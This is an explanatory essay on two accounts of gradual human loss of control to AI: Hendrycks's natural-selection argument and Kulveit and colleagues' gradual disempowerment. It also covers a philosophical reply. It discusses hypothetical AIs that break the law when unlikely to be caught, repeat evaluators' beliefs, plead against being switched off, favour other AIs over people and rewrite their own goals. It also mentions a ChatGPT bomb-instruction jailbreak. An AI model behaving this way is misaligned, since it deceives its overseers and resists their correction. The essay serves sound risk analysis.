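# Selfish AI agents or institutions that no longer need people: two accounts of how humans could lose control to AI

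## Two ways to lose control without a sudden takeover

"Loss of control" to artificial intelligence (AI) means that machines come to decide how a society runs and people can no longer reverse the change. For a long time, most writers on the subject pictured a takeover in which one very capable system turns on its makers and wins. Two more recent papers describe other ways to reach a similar outcome. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition would act on AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) much as natural selection acts on animals, and that selfish agents would spread. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need them, so people could lose control if AI removed that need, even if no AI were selfish.

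### The sudden takeover

The novelist Samuel Butler alluded to this worry in 1863, and Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good took it up in the early decades of computing. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) traces how the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later turned it into a systematic argument, which usually rests on two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not have humane aims. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

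Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It bears people no ill will, but it has a reason to get rid of them because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain matter it could use. In a similar story, which a standard textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine, also without malice, seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

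In these stories, the catastrophe also typically happens all at once. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, another philosopher of existential risk, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a series of bad ones. The winning system is usually said to have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate the world. This view still has prominent defenders, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who restated it in a book in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a strong chess program, where anyone can predict the winner even though nobody can predict the moves.

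Neither paper relies on a sudden takeover or a single actor. Hendrycks finds one nearly all-powerful AI escaping from a laboratory less plausible than a growing population of AIs that different companies and armies adapt to different purposes. His argument requires a population because selection needs one to work on. Kulveit and colleagues assume only a long series of decisions to replace people with machines, with no jump in capability and no coordinated bid for power. The process Hendrycks describes could still become fast, because he thinks many generations of AI could eventually pass within minutes.

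Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had already called the surprise takeover a stereotype and offered a story in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes institutions much better at whatever they can measure (fewer reported crimes, say, rather than fewer crimes), and human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society is going. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and these spread through the economy until a shock sets off a cascade of failures. The first part now looks like a forerunner of Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper, and the second like a forerunner of Hendrycks's. Kasirzadeh offers another alternative, in which smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs accumulate and weaken institutions until some trigger makes them collapse. Kulveit and colleagues cite it as related work, but their own scenario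 does not need a collapse. The economy might grow and elections might go on while people's influence over both shrinks.

### Natural selection without genes

Hendrycks's title invites the objection that software has no genes and no offspring. His answer relies on an abstract description of natural selection that biologists had been using for half a century. Its most cited version comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, which Hendrycks restates as follows:

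1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Retention: later members tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Where all three conditions hold, the variants that spread faster make up a growing share of the population. This is natural selection in the general sense. Fitness, in the same sense, is the rate at which people or machines copy, imitate or keep using a variant.

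Hendrycks's everyday example is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator showed simple static pages. Later ones offered different features, such as video, tabs, pop-up blockers and extensions (variation). Each new release kept most of the previous one, and rivals copied features that worked (retention). Users downloaded some browsers far more than others (differential fitness). Google Chrome spread, while Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. The example also shows that fitness differs from quality, since Internet Explorer stayed in use for years partly because some websites required it and Microsoft prevented users from removing it.

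The arithmetic is simple enough to set out. Hendrycks points to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one round of copying to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is each variant's fitness, w̄ is average fitness, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a variant and its successors. The first term is a covariance (Cov), which measures how far two quantities rise together. It is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term is an average (E) that measures how copying itself changes the trait.

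Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all browsers have tabs, and that each browser with tabs leaves three successors while each one without leaves two. If z is 1 for a browser with tabs and 0 for one without, the covariance is 0.25 and average fitness is 2.5, so the first term is 0.1. If copying is faithful, the second term is zero, and the share of browsers with tabs rises from 50% to 60% in one round. After ten rounds at the same rates, it passes 98%. Retention is on the list because if new browsers resembled their predecessors no more than they resembled any other browser, the second term would cancel the first and tabs would not spread.

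Natural selection does not require genes. Lewontin was explicit that his principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, and that a population would evolve just as well by cultural inheritance. Darwin published his theory decades before anyone understood the role of DNA. A struggle over scarce resources is not essential either. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, one of which divides faster.

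Philosophers have since refined the wording, and some of the changes matter for software. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that definitions which count offspring get cases like the bacteria wrong. If every individual of both types splits in two, but one type splits daily and the other every second day, both types have the same number of offspring per individual, yet the faster type takes over. This is why fitness is defined as a rate. He also notes that the resemblance between generations can be quite loose, as long as successors are more like their own predecessors than like individuals picked at random. This helps Hendrycks, who wants to say that even an AI that a company trains from scratch inherits something, because the company reuses the designs, data and training methods that worked last time.

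However, meeting these conditions shows only that some selection is happening. It could be weak, and the conditions don't tell us which traits will win. Lewontin warned in 1970 that biologists had an excess of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism, and almost no direct evidence. Godfrey-Smith also observes that the standard summaries of the conditions don't distinguish natural selection from artificial selection, in which people choose what to breed. So a reader can accept that AIs meet all three conditions and still ask who is doing the selecting.

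Writers on AI takeover also draw on evolution, but for a different purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as an analogy for how a single AI gets its drives. Prehistoric people who liked sugar found energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Training an AI for helpful behaviour might likewise instil some drive that nobody intended. Hendrycks's argument is about which AIs multiply once there are many of them.

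### When every AI obeys and the system still fails

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to describe whether an AI does what its designers or users want. The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues extends the term to societal systems, which are large structures, such as an economy, a state or a culture, that people take part in and that shape their lives. In both uses, alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want, not whether it is just. Markets, for example, have supported many trades that most people now find repugnant.

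One kind of alignment can exist without the other. For example, twenty haulage firms in a port city might employ human dispatchers who all belong to one union. A strike would halt the city's freight within a day, so the firms bargain over pay and hours. Then one firm installs an AI dispatcher, which costs less, and the others follow to keep their customers. Each AI does exactly what its owner asks. It doesn't lie or seek power, and it would stop if the owner told it to, so every AI would pass if tested individually. But a strike would no longer halt freight, so the dispatchers keep what the union won only as long as the firms choose to grant it. Perhaps no owner set out to break the union, and each was only trying to keep up with the other firms.

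Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage, among other effects, and say that societal systems can drift away from human interests even while each AI follows its own instructions. Hendrycks had made a similar point two years earlier: "Steering an AI agent is not the same as steering the system." He gave the example of fishers who all want the fish to last but together exhaust them. Both papers therefore hold that controlling each AI is different from controlling the system, though this is a supporting point in Hendrycks's paper and the central one in Kulveit and colleagues'.

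In the port example, however, power moved from the dispatchers to the owners, who are also people. To establish that humanity as a whole could lose control, the 2025 argument has to show that owners, voters and officials would in time lose power too.

### The two papers

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released his paper in March 2023. He says in a footnote that he simplified it for a wide audience, whereas most of his work is for researchers who run experiments on AI. Its central claim is that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own design or information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He expects this even if some developers build safe AIs, because others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete the safe ones.

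*Gradual Disempowerment* followed in January 2025. Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas were equal lead authors, and Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud were co-authors. That July, the six published an eleven-page version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. It was a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments. They mainly argue that replacing people with AI in many small steps could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI plots against anyone. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this, and they ask people who work on AI and its governance for more research. They discuss Hendrycks's paper in one sentence of their survey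 of earlier work.

In both papers, competition leads people to hand over control that they cannot take back. Hendrycks's argument is that AIs will become selfish, whereas the 2025 argument is that institutions will stop needing people. Different evidence would therefore weaken each one. If each new generation of AI turned out more honest and easier to correct than the last, Hendrycks's argument would be weaker. The 2025 argument would be almost unaffected, because obedient machines can replace workers and soldiers at least as well as devious ones. If governments and firms continued to depend on people's work and taxes, the 2025 argument would lose its main premise, but selfish AIs could still spread.

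## Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that the most influential agents will probably be selfish. His argument requires two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise apply. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that AI development lacks the special conditions under which it produces altruism.

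He also thinks the two premises reinforce each other. Selfish agents would take more control from people, and once people had less control, selection would be freer to favour selfish agents.

### Many agents, spreading at different rates

Hendrycks imagines a case in which AIs vary too little for selection to act on them. A laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple method for creating human-level intelligence and sells it so cheaply that nobody else has much reason to develop a rival. Its researchers are trustworthy, power doesn't corrupt them, and most advanced AIs have the character they chose. He considers this highly improbable. He expects users to give their agents different goals, such as fixing an operating system or planning a marketing campaign, and different limits.

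Hendrycks gives several reasons why buyers would want a variety of AI agents. Armies and advertisers need different skills, a group of models usually predicts more accurately than any one of them, and identical agents would share the same weaknesses, like a field planted with a single strain of wheat. These are good reasons to expect agents to differ in skill, but they don't show that agents will differ in honesty or respect for the law, since a thousand specialised agents could inherit the same limits from one carefully trained model. His argument that agents will differ in these ways too relies on less responsible companies choosing weaker limits.

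Retention is easier to establish. In lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks lists three ways one AI can come to resemble another. The first is copying, as when someone downloads a model and runs it on a new task. The second is modification, which includes adjusting an existing model and training a new one with designs and data that worked before. The third is imitation, in which an AI learns behaviour from other AIs, so a trait could pass between systems that share no code. The Price equation covers all three, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* uses it to follow changes in language.

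Agents differ in fitness because people adopt some more than others. Some traits that help an agent spread are ones people want, such as accuracy and low cost, but Hendrycks lists others that nobody would ask for. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Developers train models by rewarding answers that people judge to be true, which can reward a model that knows more than its judges for repeating what they already believe. An agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if it has no wish to survive. An agent that gains money and influence may do its owner's work better, which gives the owner a reason to keep it.

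People are also competing with AIs, as the paper's title implies. When a firm replaces a worker with an AI, Hendrycks counts it as a sign that selection favours the AI. He expects this to continue because of differences in hardware. Microprocessors run roughly a million to a billion times faster than neurons, and at the lower figure an AI would have the equivalent of eleven days to think for each second of a human conversation. It could also copy itself perfectly, while a person takes about twenty years to raise and educate. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make the same point by imagining a new species of human that doesn't die of old age, thinks and acts 30% faster each year, and can produce an adult child for a few thousand dollars. It seems clear to them that this species would come to have more influence over the future than ours.

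### "Don't get caught"

On the argument so far, good traits could spread as easily as bad ones. The strongest example of why competition would favour bad traits involves two agents with slightly different instructions. One company tells its agent "don't break the law". A less responsible company tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has every option the first has, plus some others. The two may behave alike most of the time, but when breaking the law would help and nobody would notice, only the second agent breaks it, so it does better over many tasks. Its owner gains on rivals, who copy the design or lose business.

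In an invented example, an illegal shortcut would save a firm $1 million, and the fine for it is $10 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is $500,000, so the looser agent takes the shortcut and gains $500,000 on average. If the chance is 20%, the expected fine is $2 million, so the looser agent declines and does exactly as well as the strict one. An agent that chooses well from all the options can expect to do at least as well as one limited to some of them. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this to businesses as well. Many obey the law, but a firm willing to steal trade secrets or deceive regulators can have an advantage when the reward is large and detection is difficult.

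This reasoning has two weak points. The looser agent has to judge the risk of detection accurately, because an overconfident one could cost its owner more in fines than it saved. The example also assumes that nobody values the strict limit, but a bank might pay more for an agent that never breaks the law, because fewer people would have to supervise it. Hendrycks accepts that some economic incentives favour safer models, but he thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. He does not try to measure either.

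### How a small advantage adds up

The Price equation shows how much difference a small advantage could make. For a trait z and fitness w, the term Cov(w, z) / w̄ measures selection, and the term E(w × Δz) / w̄ measures changes made in copying.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Hendrycks. Suppose that 10% of agents are loosely constrained, and that people make an average of 1.1 copies of each of them and 1.0 copy of each strict agent. Let z be 1 for a loosely constrained agent and 0 for a strict one, so that the average of z is the loosely constrained share. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.01, and the covariance between z and fitness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. If every copy keeps its predecessor's constraints, the second term is zero, and the loosely constrained share rises by 0.009 / 1.01, or about 0.9 percentage points.

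The loosely constrained share therefore rises only from 10% to 10.9% in one generation. But the ratio of loose agents to strict ones grows by a tenth every generation, so the share reaches 22% after ten generations, half after about 23, and 90% after about 46, without anyone deciding that most agents should be loosely constrained.

How quickly this change happens depends on how long a generation lasts. If a generation is a yearly product release, 23 of them take 23 years, and a government has time to notice and respond. If agents modify and replace each other daily, the same change takes about three weeks. The size of the advantage matters just as much. With a 1% advantage instead of 10%, the loose agents would need about 221 generations to reach half.

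Deliberate correction could enter through the second term, which *Price's equation made clear* calls "transmission" and which covers every change that doesn't come from selection. If developers retrained each new generation, and the retraining turned one in eleven copies of a loose agent into a strict one, the second term would be about −0.010 in the first generation. That is slightly more than enough to cancel the gain from selection, so the loose share would stop growing. Even if all three of Lewontin's conditions hold and selection favours loose agents, their share will therefore grow only if competition spreads the trait faster than people correct it.

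### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks's second premise depends on his unusual sense of "selfish", which he calls information-centred and which requires no intent. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals. It first infects an ant and makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't intend to harm the ant, but behaves this way because flukes whose ants climbed left more descendants.

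On this view, some behaviour that looks generous is selfish. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder protects a queen and siblings that carry much of the same genetic information. Hendrycks would likewise call AIs selfish if they helped each other and neglected people, because they would be spreading information like their own.

Many of his examples of selfish AI involve no deception or ambition:

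- An AI automates a task and leaves people without jobs, perhaps without representing what a person is.
- An AI says "ouch!" or begs its user not to turn it off, and people become reluctant to delete it.
- An AI helps engineers to build a more capable successor whose workings are harder to understand.
- An AI helps to set up a company or a piece of infrastructure that becomes so complicated that only AIs can run it.

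This sense of "selfish" makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming than it sounds. By the first example, ordinary labour-saving software might already count as selfish. AIs will almost certainly be selfish in this sense, but it doesn't follow that they will lie to their owners or resist shutdown. Hendrycks partly recognises this in a technical appendix, where he explains that selfishness does not entail power-seeking, self-preservation or collusion with other AIs. An agent that hoarded power might spread less than one that gave some of it to its successors, and an agent might sacrifice itself for others like it. In the main text, though, he moves quickly from "selfish" to "deceptive" and "power-seeking", with "weak moral constraints". That step needs its own support, most of which comes from the example of the two instructions.

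In his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks states the premise more carefully. He stresses that selfish behaviour can also be cooperative, as when chimpanzees groom each other because they are likely to have the favour returned. He argues that altruism is unstable, using the example of foxes that share all their food, even at great cost to themselves. In a bad winter, one fox steals from the common store, and her cubs survive while others starve. If the cubs inherit the habit, thieves make up more of the next generation, and the sharing breaks down over time.

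### Why AIs might not cooperate with people

Altruism does evolve, however. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night, and sterile ants work all their lives for a queen's offspring, so selection could perhaps also produce AIs that treat people well. In response, Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain cooperation and argues that several would fail between AIs and people, or even make matters worse.

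One animal may help another because it expects the favour back (direct reciprocity), or because a reputation for helping will bring help from others (indirect reciprocity). Both can sustain cooperation among entirely selfish individuals, but only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks people would have little to offer AIs far more capable than them. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens because the two have no strong reciprocal relationship.

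Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to choose cooperative AIs at first. People now pay for AIs, supply them with electricity and decide which ones to keep, so AIs that serve people well have an obvious advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that reciprocity will fail later, when AIs run most processes and deal mainly with each other. If AIs thought at least hundreds of times faster than people, consulting a person would only slow them down. This prediction depends on a premise that Kulveit and colleagues would later make central, that AI will remove the need for what people supply.

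**Kin selection.** A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this happens. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, with both measured in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. An act that costs the helper one offspring must therefore give a sibling more than two extra offspring for selection to favour it.

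Hendrycks writes that kin selection happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness", but cost divided by benefit has to be less than relatedness. He expects kin selection to make AIs favour each other over people, and the mistake doesn't undermine that conclusion. If relatedness between an AI and a person is close to zero, almost any cost of helping is too high, relative to the benefit, for selection to favour it. Relatedness between two copies of the same model is close to one, so selection would favour helping whenever the benefit was greater than the cost.

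He adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that they would not like AIs to treat them as they treat cows. The comparison is vivid but loose, because relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene for helping. Two species can share a great deal of DNA without meeting that test. For the same reason, a language model does not count as related to people just because it learns from human writing and so carries a lot of human information. Helping people would also have to lead to more copies of whatever made the model helpful. That could happen if people chose which models to copy, but it would then be reciprocity and would last only as long as their choices counted.

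**Group selection** may favour cooperation, because groups of cooperators may do better than groups of quarrelling individuals. Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. A mixed group of AIs and people might benefit in the same way, but only if the people added something. Hendrycks expects groups of only AIs to do better than mixed groups eventually, and he compares mixed groups to a jury of adults and toddlers. Group selection can also make groups more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards others.

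One objection to Hendrycks's argument is that more intelligent AIs might also be wiser, and work out that they ought to treat people well. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that human concern widened over history from the family and tribe to other nations and races, and AIs might continue the process. Hendrycks replies that anyone who relies on this must believe three things: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and that AIs will act on them. He allows that each might be true, but considers it folly to bet humanity's future on all three.

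His doubts about the second are the most interesting. A utilitarian AI, which aims for the greatest total pleasure, might conclude that people use too much space and energy and that digital minds would produce more pleasure with the same resources. An AI that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics might refuse to kill or lie to people but have no duty to give them good lives. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their place in it. An AI might reason this way and still leave people out, just as people who try the exercise rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow. He shows that several respected theories could have bad results for people, but he doesn't come close to showing that they would.

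Hendrycks regards three further mechanisms as more promising, namely incentives, consciences and institutions that restrain bullies, and he builds his remedies on them.

Hendrycks's case is strongest on reciprocity and kin selection, because both depend on measurable conditions that very capable AIs might not meet. But all four arguments assume that AIs would help people only if doing so helped the AIs spread. People could also train an AI to be kind even if kindness didn't help it spread. To rule that out, Hendrycks has to return to his first premise and argue that less kind competitors would displace such an AI.

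### Fitness convergence

The most extreme version of the argument concerns AIs that can rewrite their own goals, which animals could never do. Natural selection gave animals hunger, lust and fear, which usually led to offspring, but it gave almost none of them a wish to have as many descendants as possible. People also value beauty, friendship and pleasure, and often choose them over having more children.

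Hendrycks suggests that some AIs might edit themselves to value their own fitness directly. An AI that valued anything else would sometimes spend resources on it and lose ground to competitors that spent everything on spreading. Over time, the values of the surviving AIs would converge on fitness as the main goal, and other values would disappear. He calls this fitness convergence. The name echoes instrumental convergence, but in fitness convergence AIs come to share final goals as well as means.

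This could happen even if the first generation of AIs had excellent values. But AIs would need to be free to change their own goals, competition would have to be so fierce that even slight waste was fatal, and no authority, human or artificial, could be able to stop the worst offenders. An AI that openly valued nothing except its own spread would also give everyone else a reason to cooperate against it. Hendrycks presents this as a possibility, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it, because an agent that spreads by evading the law need not care whether it spreads, any more than the fluke does.

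### Has competition already made AI less safe?

Hendrycks also argues that, as AI has developed, the most successful systems have had fewer and fewer of the properties that help people keep them safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million moves per second according to explicit rules. Engineers could inspect and explain those rules, and its components did separate jobs. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It could also learn other games, such as Go, but nobody could read its strategy from its code.

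Large language models went further, learning arithmetic and programming from text without being specifically taught these skills. Their makers discovered some of their abilities only after release. Within days of OpenAI launching its chatbot, ChatGPT, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although OpenAI had tried to make it refuse. Hendrycks notes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them. He thinks developers gave up some control at each stage to compete.

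The leading systems became harder to understand as they became more capable, but a few landmark systems aren't enough to show why. Developers adopted deep learning, the technique behind AlphaZero and language models, because it worked better, and the systems became opaque as a result. These examples don't show that opacity itself helped the systems spread. In his appendix, Hendrycks himself follows Godfrey-Smith in requiring that a trait partly cause the differences in fitness, not merely accompany them. If opacity is only a side effect, a method for understanding the inside of a neural network could remove it without making the AI much less competitive. But if it helps an AI spread, for instance by hiding behaviour that would put buyers off, competition would work against any such method.

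The comparison also makes the older programs look better than they should. Deep Blue was easy to control partly because it could only play chess, so it couldn't answer dangerous requests and didn't need to refuse them.

Hendrycks and colleagues add a history of companies to this history of machines. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity without needing to make money. In 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left to found Anthropic, which was meant to focus more on safety but became convinced that it had to sell products too. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that good intentions "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

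The example shows competition changing how a company behaves. It is a weaker example of natural selection, because neither company failed and gave way to a more ruthless one. Hendrycks concedes in the textbook that the process does not rest on "actual selection events". Researchers change course because of what they expect would happen if they didn't. This matters for his argument, because they could act differently if their expectations changed. A binding rule on every company, for example, would change what each expected to lose by being careful.

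### How the argument differs from accounts of failed training

Most earlier arguments for danger from AI began with something going wrong in training, such as an AI coming to value a means to its goal as an end in itself. Hendrycks sets out the contrast in a long table, and these are its main points:

| | Failed training, as Hendrycks describes it | Hendrycks's account |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | A flaw in training produces an AI hostile to people | Competition spreads selfish traits |
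| AIs that matter | One, in the leading laboratory | Many, already acting in the world |
| Intent | The AI intends to disempower people | Selfish behaviour is enough, with or without intent |
| Misalignment | Any amount leads to disaster | Some is inevitable, and the amount matters |
| What people should aim for | One airtight technical solution | Many partial measures, both social and technical |

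He considers his own account more robust because selection will take place wherever the three conditions hold, whereas a particular flaw in training might never occur, or engineers might fix it. He also thinks that competition rules out some of the stranger scenarios. An AI obsessed with paperclips would not be very fit among AIs without that obsession, because it would spend effort on paperclips that they could spend on gaining customers or copying themselves.

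Hendrycks simplifies the other side's position, and some accounts draw on both explanations. The influence-seeking AIs in Christiano's 2019 story, for example, arise from a failure of training and then spread by selection. The two explanations fit together because selection can only spread traits that already exist, and flawed training is one way for a bad trait to appear. Better training would therefore help on Hendrycks's account too, since there would be fewer bad variants for competition to spread.

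### How strong would the selection be?

Hendrycks says an advantage of his argument is that it turns the risk into a question of degree. He writes that the three conditions guarantee some natural selection, so the remaining question is how intense the selection pressure will be. He expects it to be high if AIs adapt rapidly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is fierce. He considers high pressure plausible but does not estimate how high it will be.

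The textbook illustrates intensity with birds' beaks. Birds with beaks of any shape may survive when food is plentiful, but when it is scarce, only those with the best beaks for the remaining food do, and the next generation has mostly that kind of beak. Greater variety also speeds up change, because a useful variant is more likely to exist already. Variety has the same effect in the illustration with loose and strict agents. The loose agents' advantage adds 0.9 percentage points to their share in a generation when they make up 10% of the population, and the same advantage adds 2.4 points when the population is evenly divided.

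However, the direction of selection is also uncertain. If people copied loosely constrained agents 0.9 times for every time they copied other agents, the loosely constrained agents' share would fall from 10% to 9.1% in one generation, and more intense selection would eliminate them sooner. Hendrycks acknowledges in the textbook that being safer than the alternatives may help an AI to spread, but adds that merely appearing safer might help too. In the example of the two instructions, the looser agent had an advantage because the chance of detection was only 5%. With the same fine and a 20% chance of detection, it would have no advantage, and if customers also refused to deal with firms whose agents might break the law, competition would favour the strict agent.

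## The reply that AIs are bred by people, not by nature

Regulators and customers can make a law-breaking agent unprofitable. If these people determine which agents spread, AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base a detailed reply to Hendrycks on that comparison in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They accept that AIs may undergo natural selection in the general sense, but deny that this is a reason to expect selfish AIs.

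### Dogs meet all three conditions

Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others, so all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. But humans have often killed dogs that threatened people, or at least stopped those dogs from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient.

This is domestication, in which people control which variants reproduce. A population goes feral when it escapes that control and spreads by its own success. Control can be partial, and many biologists consider house cats only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. In Boudry and Friederich's view, AIs are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, release and copy. They would go feral if they began to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do.

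Boudry and Friederich's main charge is that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AIs will meet Lewontin's three minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, but then predicts the traits that evolve under blind selection, where nobody does the choosing. Hendrycks deliberately set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection, explaining in his appendix that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether the three conditions hold, but they think it determines whether the resulting creatures are selfish.

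Darwin relied on the same continuity. He began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who set out to improve their animals, then discussed "unconscious selection", in which people favour some animals without planning to change the breed, and only then turned to nature. But he noted that the results differ: "Man selects only for his own good", whereas nature selects for the good of the creature itself.

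The charge succeeds against inferring directly from "AIs undergo selection" that "AIs will be selfish". It also applies to Hendrycks's information-centred sense of "selfish", which fits even domesticated animals. In that sense, one could say that a cocker spaniel's genes produce floppy ears to manipulate people into copying them. Boudry and Friederich call such talk misleading, though not strictly wrong, because people's taste in dogs already explains the ears.

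But the charge does not apply to the example of the two instructions, which never relied on blind selection. The less responsible company knowingly chooses the looser agent because that agent earns more. Boudry and Friederich themselves acknowledge that breeding produces whatever the breeders select for. Some owners bred fighting dogs to be vicious. An army that kept only its most lethal AIs would have thoroughly domesticated ones, and Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

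### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich support the comparison with a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who holds that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He places populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully their members copy themselves and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most animals are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, while empires are marginal because they grow at different rates but have no distinct offspring.

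AI development seems to Boudry and Friederich to be a marginal case of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so AIs have a tangled family tree. Engineers often replace a whole design at once, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. Above all, people with some foresight influence both which variants arise and which survive.

The borrowing and the large steps do little to weaken Hendrycks's argument. Bacteria also borrow genes from one another, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. If rival companies copied a profitable but dangerous feature from each other, it would spread faster than it could within one company's products. Large steps matter more for complicated traits that selection has to build up gradually than for a change of a couple of words, such as from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law".

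Foresight is a better reason, but Boudry and Friederich apply it too broadly. They suggest that even AIs that escaped human control and redesigned themselves would not be subject to blind selection, because they would be intelligent enough to plan their own evolution. This may be true, but people benefit from domestication because they do the selecting, and an AI that planned its own successors could select for its own benefit. Boudry and Friederich accept that such scenarios could be dangerous, but argue that natural selection would not be the cause.

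### When competition directs the breeders

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding, and one of his answers in the appendix is that competition also influences what the breeders select for. A company can select cautious AIs, but if its rivals select profitable ones and win its customers, it will have to change its criteria or shrink. So even if people made every decision about which AIs to copy, the results might be ones that none of them wanted.

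Darwin's unconscious selection is a better model for how AIs are selected than deliberate breeding or natural selection. Breeders who gave bulldogs flat faces did not want dogs that struggle to breathe, but the two traits go together. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced a similar side effect in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They charged AI agents for the length of their answers but not for mistakes, and average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

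Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and one that neglects safety can lose its passengers' trust or go out of business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and led to expensive legal settlements, which contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Better engineering also helped make flying safer, as did national and international regulation.

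Nuclear power is their other example. Safety standards rose, although some early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would gradually erode them. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that civilian reactors did much to spread nuclear weapons. Some countries used them to support weapons programmes early on, but others have since used help with peaceful nuclear power as leverage to discourage such programmes.

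They concede two differences between these technologies and AI:

- **Range of use.** A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known dangers, such as a loss of coolant that melts the core. A general-purpose AI could help a terrorist to make a biological weapon, help a few people to seize power, or do harm in ways nobody has foreseen. Boudry and Friederich grant that this makes regulation harder. But they expect people to test such a system in more ways as well, which would add to the pressures that people control.
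- **Opacity.** Engineers understand how a reactor works much better than how a neural network reaches its answers. Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history breeders knew nothing about genes and still managed to domesticate animals and plants, although experiments sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

The examples show that competition doesn't necessarily make a technology more dangerous, but they are less useful for predicting when it will. Airline customers are on board when a plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to pay for safety. With the looser agent, the customer gets the profit while someone else suffers the harm.

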